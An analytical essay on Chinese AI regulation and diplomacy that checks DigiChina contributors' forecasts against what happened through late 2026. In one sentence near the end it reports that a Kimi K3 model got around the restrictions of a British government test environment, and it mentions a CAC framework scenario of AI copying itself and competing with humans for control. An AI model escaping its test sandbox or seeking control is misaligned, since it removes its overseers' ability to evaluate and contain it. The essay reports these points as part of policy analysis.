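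The final text kept the long list of forbidden content, the registry, the labels and the provider's responsibility for what a model produces, and the CAC had used versions of all of these before. The CAC weakened demands that were both new and technically difficult, such as guaranteed accuracy and retraining by a deadline. A careful reader in April could have used that distinction to guess which clauses were most likely to be weakened, though one set of rules is not enough to establish a general pattern.

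### How the April Forum did

DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* collects comments from contributors who had about a week to read the draft, several of whom found its weak points.

Helen Toner of CSET, then also on OpenAI's board, noticed that Article 2 mentioned research while every later article applied to providers of products and services. She called this a "seeming contradiction" and wondered whether later drafts would address it. The final text addressed it by exempting research that does not lead to a public service.

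Toner also doubted the rule on application programming interfaces (APIs). The draft made a model's provider responsible for everything other companies' products generated through its API, even when those companies' design choices caused the problem. She expected practical difficulties and was curious whether the provision would survive, which it largely did. Article 22 still counts anyone offering a model through an API as a provider, and Article 9 still makes providers responsible as producers of content. The new service agreements let the parties divide some duties, but Sun and Zeng concluded that a provider could not use one to shift all its liability to users.

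Toner's most consequential forecast was about data. She thought the most likely effect of the strict and vague training rules was that Chinese developers would "struggle to assemble the enormous datasets" needed to keep up with foreign competitors. They kept up well enough for DeepSeek to release R1 in early 2025. In July 2026, ITHome reported, an NDRC spokesman said that DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, had released models with about a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Parameter counts measure size rather than quality, but training models that large usually takes a great deal of data. These successes do not refute Toner's reasoning, because the CAC later weakened the rule her forecast depended on, but they show the risk of predicting an industry's future from a draft.

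Kimball Chen, a student editor at DigiChina, wrote that the accuracy requirement could burden companies "if enacted without revisions", because language models learn patterns in text and have no built-in test of truth. He also wrote that the draft did not define accuracy, so a company could not know whether an incomplete answer would count as false. The CAC replaced the requirement with a duty to make an effort, so his conditional forecast was never tested, but he had correctly identified a clause that could not work as written.

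Sheehan's comment has held up best. He argued that writing separate rules for each application left regulators playing "whack-a-mole" but also gave them tools to reuse. The draft covered almost the same outputs as the deep synthesis rules, with "code" in place of "virtual scenes", and borrowed the algorithm registry from the recommendation rules. The final version kept the registry and the deep synthesis labels, and dropped the word "code", which the draft had added. In December 2025 the CAC published another draft, on AI services that imitate human personalities and interact emotionally with users, according to Chambers, a legal publisher. Dai Xin, a law professor at Peking University, made Sheehan's point about reusable tools in a July 2026 interview with *Legal Daily*, crediting China with a set developed for social media, games and online shopping.

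Rogier Creemers recognized the draft as the kind of content regulation the CAC had produced since 2014. He was right, and the final version is even closer to those older rules. It calls providers "producers of online information content", a category from CAC rules of 2019, where the draft had used a new and undefined term. His predictions about the market were less accurate. He expected Chinese services to become narrow tools for particular tasks and make fewer headlines than Western ones, and remarked that people don't usually ask a car or toaster for relationship advice. But DeepSeek made many headlines, and by late 2025 AI companions were common enough for the CAC to draft rules about them.

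Some contributors took the draft's severity too literally. Caroline Meinhardt called it "a clear signal" that the government was ready to crack down on data collection, but three months later the ban on profiling was gone. Luo and her colleague Xuezi Dan mostly asked what the text meant, including whether "the public" covered business customers and whether foreign providers had to comply. The final text exempts a company's internal use but never defines "the public", so it is less clear about business customers than about foreign providers.

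### Enforcement since 2023

Paul Triolo expected the rules to work mainly as a deterrent at first. He doubted that the CAC, whose experience was in censoring content, had the technical capacity to evaluate AI models. Keyword filtering would not be enough when users could ask a chatbot anything, so companies would have to build political limits into the models.

The available cases give him some support. *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (Zhong, 2026), an article in China's prosecutors' newspaper about the difficulties of governing AI, describes two from 2025. In September, the Ministry of Public Security found that a supplier of AI training data had processed face data without the required privacy assessment. Local police penalized the company and ordered it to fix the problem. In August, prosecutors in Shanghai's Xuhui district found that a company's model would generate pictures of soldiers who were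 smoking, tattooed or wearing revealing clothes.

Officials were watching AI companies, but police and prosecutors handled these cases. The first involved a failure to protect personal information, which the privacy law already covered. Neither case shows the CAC investigating a model under the Generative AI Measures. Two examples chosen by a newspaper also cannot show how often violations go unpunished. Regulators can refuse a filing, so they may seldom need to punish anyone afterward.

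Labels are easier for outsiders to check. Separate measures that took effect in September 2025 require a visible label on AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's data. Zhong reports that many short videos, illustrated posts and livestreams still contained unlabeled AI material a year later. But a university team said that in one case, hidden labels had helped cut the time needed to trace the source of a fake news story from an average of 72 hours to 12.

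The legal rank of the Generative AI Measures also limits their use in court. Zeng Lin, a lawyer quoted by Zhong, explained that the Measures are departmental rules and mainly create duties toward regulators. A judge can refer to them when deciding how careful a company should have been, but cannot base a copyright infringement ruling directly on them.

### DigiChina's comparison of the privacy law

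DigiChina had published a thorough comparison of versions two years earlier, when China passed the Personal Information Protection Law. It had already translated both public drafts and analyzed the changes between them. DigiChina (2021) could therefore concentrate on what was new in the final text. The contributors chose seven subjects:

- price discrimination by algorithm
- data about children under 14
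- transfers of data abroad
- the right to move one's data to another service
- the government's own handling of data
- the data of people who have died
- the different duties of large and small companies

For each subject, the contributors compared the earlier wording with the final article, explained the context and identified what remained uncertain. For example, the second draft had required automated decisions to be transparent and fair, and the final law added an explicit ban on using them for price discrimination. The contributors linked this addition to public complaints and to two rules that the market regulator had proposed in the preceding weeks. They then asked how officials would prove a violation, since earlier accusations had come from customers comparing prices, not from anyone examining the code.

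The contributors were also careful about motives. They noted that no explanation had been given when legislators deleted a clause that barred state bodies from disclosing personal information, and that a general article still imposed a similar duty. Checking for a deleted duty elsewhere in the law would have prevented the Library of Congress' misleading account of data sources in 2023.

Unlike the generative AI rules, which were loosened after the draft, the privacy law became stricter. Its final revision gave companies several new duties, including stricter handling of children's data and responsibility for protecting data after it leaves China. Neither case is a reliable guide to how other Chinese drafts will change. The two may have changed differently because the public wanted protection from companies in 2021, while in 2023 the government wanted those companies to catch up with ChatGPT.

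### The AI law that has not arrived

Morrison Foerster's briefing *China* (2023) reported that the State Council had put a draft Artificial Intelligence Law on its 2023 legislative plan. That August, a team led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released a scholars' draft. It proposed a National AI Office and a "negative list" of AI activities requiring a government permit. Developers of foundation models would have to publish a yearly report from a mostly independent body.

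In DigiChina's Forum on the text, several contributors noted that the law's strictness would depend on the negative list, and that the scholars had not said what would be on it. Mingli Shi doubted that a new office would end the rivalry between regulators unless existing agencies lost some of their powers. She pointed out that supervision was still fragmented even though the privacy law had put the CAC in charge of coordination.

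Webster explained in his introduction that scholars' drafts sometimes feed directly into an official bill, but sometimes the process falters. A government office had asked scholars at the same academy to work on a privacy law, and they produced a draft in 2005. The effort then stalled until legislators returned to it in the late 2010s. By then, technology and the law had changed so much that little of the 2005 text is visible in the 2021 law. Webster therefore treated the AI draft as early evidence of how some influential scholars were thinking, and did not predict whether it would become law.

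Others were more confident. The China Project reported in July 2023 that an initial official draft was expected in late 2024. Sun and Zeng described the academy's proposal as a likely precursor to a broader law. In March 2024, another group of scholars published its own version, which CSET translated as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024).

More than three years after the first scholars' draft, Webster's caution looks justified. In March 2026, the head of the legislature's Standing Committee promised more research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). In its legislative plan that May, China's State Council called for faster progress on a comprehensive law for the "healthy development" of AI. The Standing Committee's own plan was less urgent. It called for the responsible bodies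 to proceed with research and drafting, and any review of a bill would depend on circumstances.

Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the academy, defended the slow approach in the *Legal Daily* interview. He said China's path is to make rules for separate fields first and pass a unified law when conditions are ripe. He also wanted the registry and security assessments, which now rest on departmental rules, to be eventually written into higher-level law.

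According to Red Star News, a group of scholars at Zhejiang University released another proposal for an AI law in autumn 2026, with 99 articles in eight chapters, cut from 174 over five rounds of revision. Academics interviewed in Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) said the proposal responded to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many procedures before launch.

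On November 3, 2026, an NDRC official again promised to speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin noted the next day that China still had no national AI law. The legislature's Standing Committee was in session that week. Xinhua's *Chinese legislators hear reports on bill deliberations* (2026) listed bills on water, Antarctica and cross-border corruption, among others, but the only AI item it mentioned was ratifying an agreement to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

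## What can be learned from leaders' speeches and diplomatic proposals?

Leaders' speeches and diplomatic proposals have no legal force, but people study them for signs of what the government will do next. Since 2025, DigiChina's contributors have made forecasts from several such texts, and enough time has passed to check some of those forecasts.

### The Politburo study session of April 2025

The Politburo holds a study session about every six weeks, usually in the afternoon after a full meeting. Each session covers one policy subject, according to a translator's note by CSET. An outside expert lectures, and Xi gives a speech. Leaders use most sessions to announce views they already hold, and the lecture is unlikely to surprise Xi. An anonymous writer in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese policy and technology, described a professor who spent over three months preparing for a session in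 2013, and lecturers may go through three dress rehearsals.

New policy sometimes follows a Politburo study session. In 2021, the industry ministry's guidance on blockchain quoted a session held two years earlier, in 2019. Nine generals were removed in December 2023, five months after a session on military governance. Because the gaps vary so much, the date of a session is a poor guide to when action will follow.

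The Politburo held its second session on AI on April 25, 2025; the first was in October 2018. In DigiChina's Forum, Helen Toner found the readout notable mainly for its consistency with past messages. As evidence, she noted that Xinhua had not mentioned generative AI, large language models, agents or artificial general intelligence (AGI). The lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was an "old-school" researcher in computer vision. Toner added that the readout gave only a brief glimpse of the Party's thinking, and that regulators were clearly paying attention to newer systems.

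Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment focused on what Xinhua had included. Xi spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for faster work on laws and ethical guidelines. Singer wrote that "these concrete directives signal imminent regulatory action".

Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an organization that works on AI safety, drew a weaker conclusion from the same passages: Xi's speech "amplifies rather than redirects" existing policy. They agreed that "unprecedented" was new and that a whole paragraph on safety was unusual. But they had seen similar monitoring and emergency mechanisms in ethics guidelines from 2021 and in a February 2025 revision of the national emergency plan. Standards bodies already had detailed work plans, so Wagner and Zhou could not tell whether the speech would speed anything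 up.

The 2018 readout, in DigiChina's translation, makes it possible to separate the old wording from the new.

| Subject | October 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | "potential risks" to analyze and prevent | "unprecedented risks and challenges" |
| Aim | AI that is 安全、可靠、可控 (safe or secure, reliable, controllable) | The same phrase |
| Laws and ethics | "establish and improve" them | "speed up" their formulation and improvement |
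| Response to danger | No specific system | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| Other countries | Competition for the initiative in technology | Help for poorer countries and shared governance rules |

Part of Singer's evidence was old, since Xi had already asked for laws and ethical principles in 2018. The urgency and the emergency systems were new, but Xi named no law, agency or deadline, so "concrete" was too strong a word. Toner's and Singer's readings are compatible, because a speech can omit new technologies and still contain stronger language about risk.

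Singer also argued that Xi had borrowed the phrase "global public good" from a 2024 statement on AI safety by an international group of scientists. The writer in ChinaTalk pointed out that Xi's word was 国际, "international", which Xinhua had mistranslated as "global". Xi also called AI itself the public good, while the scientists had meant AI safety. He might still have picked up the phrase from them, but the similar wording is weak evidence that he had adopted their concerns.

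### What China did after the session

The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective January 1, 2026. A new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical norms and strengthening "risk monitoring, assessment, and safety supervision". The language resembles Xi's, and legislators added it after the Politburo session in April 2025. The revision was already under way by then, as the CAC had published a draft in September 2022 and the legislature had released another in March 2025.

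Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025) includes a translation of the legislators' account of the changes. The legislators credited the AI article, Article 20, to suggestions from Standing Committee members, local authorities and the public. For another new article, on making China a "cyber power", they cited Xi's thinking. If the study session had prompted the AI article, they would have had good reason to mention it, though official accounts of motives are often incomplete. Whatever its origin, Article 20 gives companies no duties and sets no penalties.

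Work on safety guidance had also started earlier. In September 2024, a framework released under the CAC's guidance included a scenario in which a future AI system obtains resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report. An expanded version followed in September 2025, with a warning about a sudden "leap" in intelligence. The rules on labeling AI content that took effect that month did not result from the session either, because the agencies had issued them in March.

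The best evidence for Singer came after the session. In December 2025 the CAC published its draft on humanlike AI services, though that subject is not in Xinhua's readout. In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents, telling developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior. The guidelines make monitoring and response tasks for companies, but they came 13 months after the session, and guidelines normally have less legal force than measures.

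Emergency response systems seem to have made the least progress. Xi was still calling for them in July 2026. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that in September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for swiftly establishing a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, which suggests that no such system existed yet.

Singer was right that more regulation was coming, but he probably expected it too soon, and little of it can be traced to the session. The readout was a better guide to economic priorities than to regulation. Kristy Loke wrote in the Forum that China thought it could win its competition with the United States by getting AI into wide use, without racing to AGI. Xinhua had put "strongly oriented toward applications" in its headline, and the State Council issued the "AI+" plan four months later.

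### The Global AI Governance Action Plan

On July 26, 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China released a 13-point proposal for other countries to consider. Webster, who was at the conference, called the proposal's language "pretty fluffy" in his interview with Hendrix. He said it did not commit China to anything specific and that no other government had signed it, but that it might indicate what China would try to accomplish in the next few years.

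The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains few specific commitments by China. It presents nearly every point as something that "we" call for, encourage or need to do, and "we" can mean the whole world. It includes no budget and assigns no task to a Chinese agency.

It is harder to say what readers could have predicted from the plan. The largest result of that conference was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which the plan does not mention. Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed it in his speech on the day the plan came out, according to Geopolitechs. Someone who read only the plan would have expected China to work through the United Nations, which the plan calls "the main channel" for carrying out an existing UN agreement on digital technology. The plan also supports two new UN bodies, a scientific panel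 on AI and a regular dialogue on governing it. One reason for this preference, as Webster had explained, is China's veto in the Security Council.

A year later, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish WAICO in Shanghai. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), citing Caixin, describes WAICO as an attempt to shape technology governance "outside the United Nations system". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), calls it an independent body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and called WAICO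 a "natural development" of a proposal Xi made in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China will presumably have more influence in an organization that it proposed and hosts, though WAICO was not a break with the UN.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, was cautious about WAICO in DigiChina's July 2026 Forum. She noted that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance organizations had not been very successful, and said she would wait to see a broader range of countries join. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that eight more countries joined soon after the ceremony and that WAICO had not yet settled its leadership. By November it had 38 founding members and China had ratified the agreement, according to a foreign ministry spokesman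 quoted in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026). He said China was "taking the lead" in ratifying, which suggests that most other members had not yet ratified it.

The 2025 plan was a better guide to smaller promises. It called on leading countries to offer AI training to developing ones, and in July 2026 Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years, or about a thousand a year for the whole developing world. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that at the same conference the NDRC and other departments issued an action plan on international cooperation in eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development. All three subjects are in the 2025 plan, but its 13 points range from clean power to children's digital skills, so some overlap was almost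 certain.

### Xi's speech of July 2026

Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in person for the first time on July 17, 2026. State media published the whole speech in English (Xi, *Full text*, 2026), so readers could study his words instead of a summary. He valued China's core "smart economy" industries at 1 trillion yuan or more, which would match the AIDP's 2030 target for the core AI industry if the two categories are the same.

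Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS explained in the Forum why the word 可控 (*kěkòng*), "controllable", was hard to interpret. Chinese officials have long said that AI must be controllable, but depending on the context, they may mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In this speech Xi also called for measures to "forestall loss of control", using the word 失控 (*shīkòng*), which Arcesati thought probably referred to AI systems that misbehave. This was his first known mention of that risk for AI in particular, though in January he had raised it at a Politburo session about future technologies in general.

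She did not conclude that China's leaders share the worries of AI safety researchers, many of whom fear a superintelligent system whose goals differ from its makers' intentions. An essay published the day before in the Party's main theory journal defined human control more broadly, to include preserving people's own judgment and power. The CAC's framework shows that Chinese regulators had known about the researchers' scenario since at least 2024, but Xi himself did not use the term until 2026.

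Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, saw a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". In earlier speeches, she wrote, safety tended to come last or get a brief mention in a list. Xi now made risk the second of his four main points and called for early warning systems. Lu attributed the shift to Chinese models approaching the frontier, which meant safety no longer seemed a distant problem. She was right about the order but overstated the contrast, because the April 2025 readout already had a separate paragraph on safety that included early warning systems.

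Schaefer made the most specific forecast. Because the speech called for laws, monitoring and emergency response, she expected tighter regulation "in the immediate future", most likely more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what companies could release. But Singer had based his forecast on almost the same list 15 months earlier, and quick action had not followed.

### After the speech

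Several efforts that could be mistaken for results of the speech began before it. ITHome reported that the NDRC promised on July 31 to speed up the AI law, but China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) had described the same intention on July 5. Four days before Xi spoke, Richard Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) reported that the authorities were building a safety benchmark for AI models, covering problems such as data leaks and false answers.

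The most important new document was a draft list of export controls, published on October 16, 2026, in which the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalog of banned and restricted exports, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The ministries would ban the export of core technology from large models trained on the most sensitive national data, and from agents that serve defense or critical infrastructure. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that they would not restrict foreigners' access to Chinese models through APIs. Technology already released as open source would be exempt.

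Officials had been discussing such controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies since June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. Arcesati had mentioned press reports of possible restrictions and asked whether the motive was AI safety or fear of losing technology. The draft suggests the latter, because its restrictions depend on what data a model was trained on and whom it serves, not on whether it might escape control. The draft is also somewhat at odds with the speech, in which Xi promised more openness and criticized "overstretching the national security concept" in AI.

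The draft had practical effects before the comment period ended on November 15. Companies have to register before exporting a listed technology. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad, according to a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, quoted in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). This supports another of Schaefer's readings, that China was not ready to give up on open-source AI.

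Her forecast about testing is difficult to check from outside. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31, or 3.6 percent, and only nine had results published by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nearly all of that period came before the speech, and companies may test models without publishing the results. Existing rules also let regulators demand more tests without announcing it. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) argued in August that China already had the means to hold back a dangerous model.

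If stricter rules do come, Xi's speech will be only one possible cause, because either of two other events could have prompted them on its own. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 model got around the restrictions of a British government test environment. In September, Chen Yixin warned that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure.

### Can the middle reading be wrong?

DigiChina's contributors usually neither dismiss a text nor treat it as a program. A skeptic could object that this position fits any outcome, since the text can be called a signal if China acts and less than a commitment if it doesn't. Webster's comment that the 2025 plan "may point to" what China will attempt is open to this objection, because it would have been consistent with WAICO succeeding or never existing.

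The objection is weaker against contributors who said what they expected to happen. Some of their claims could have failed.

| Claim | What would count against it | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Singer, 2025: regulatory action is "imminent" | No new AI rules within several months | Mostly wrong on timing; a new draft took eight months |
| Loke, 2025: China favors wide use of AI over chosen AGI champions | A large public program for AGI | Right so far |
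| Toner, 2025: help for the Global South will remain a theme | Its absence from later speeches and plans | Right, though she called it "a safe bet" |
| Schaefer, 2026: stricter rules on testing and release | No such rules within several months | Partly right; a draft on exports, little visible on testing |

Wagner and Zhou's "amplifies rather than redirects" and Lu's "posture shift" are not specific enough for the table, since neither came with a deadline or an expected measure, but both are still useful. Wagner and Zhou's view, for example, can be tested. They reasoned that standards bodies already had their own work plans. If they were right, most of what followed should have started before April 2025. A new regulator or a licensing system that nobody had been working on would have been evidence against them. The history of the Cybersecurity Law, the labeling rules and the safety framework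 supports them, while the guidelines on agents are a possible exception.

The same check would work for Xi's 2026 speech, and it would be more convincing if contributors listed in advance the projects already under way. A list made that July would have included the AI law, the safety benchmark and the export controls, leaving less reason to credit the speech with any of them.
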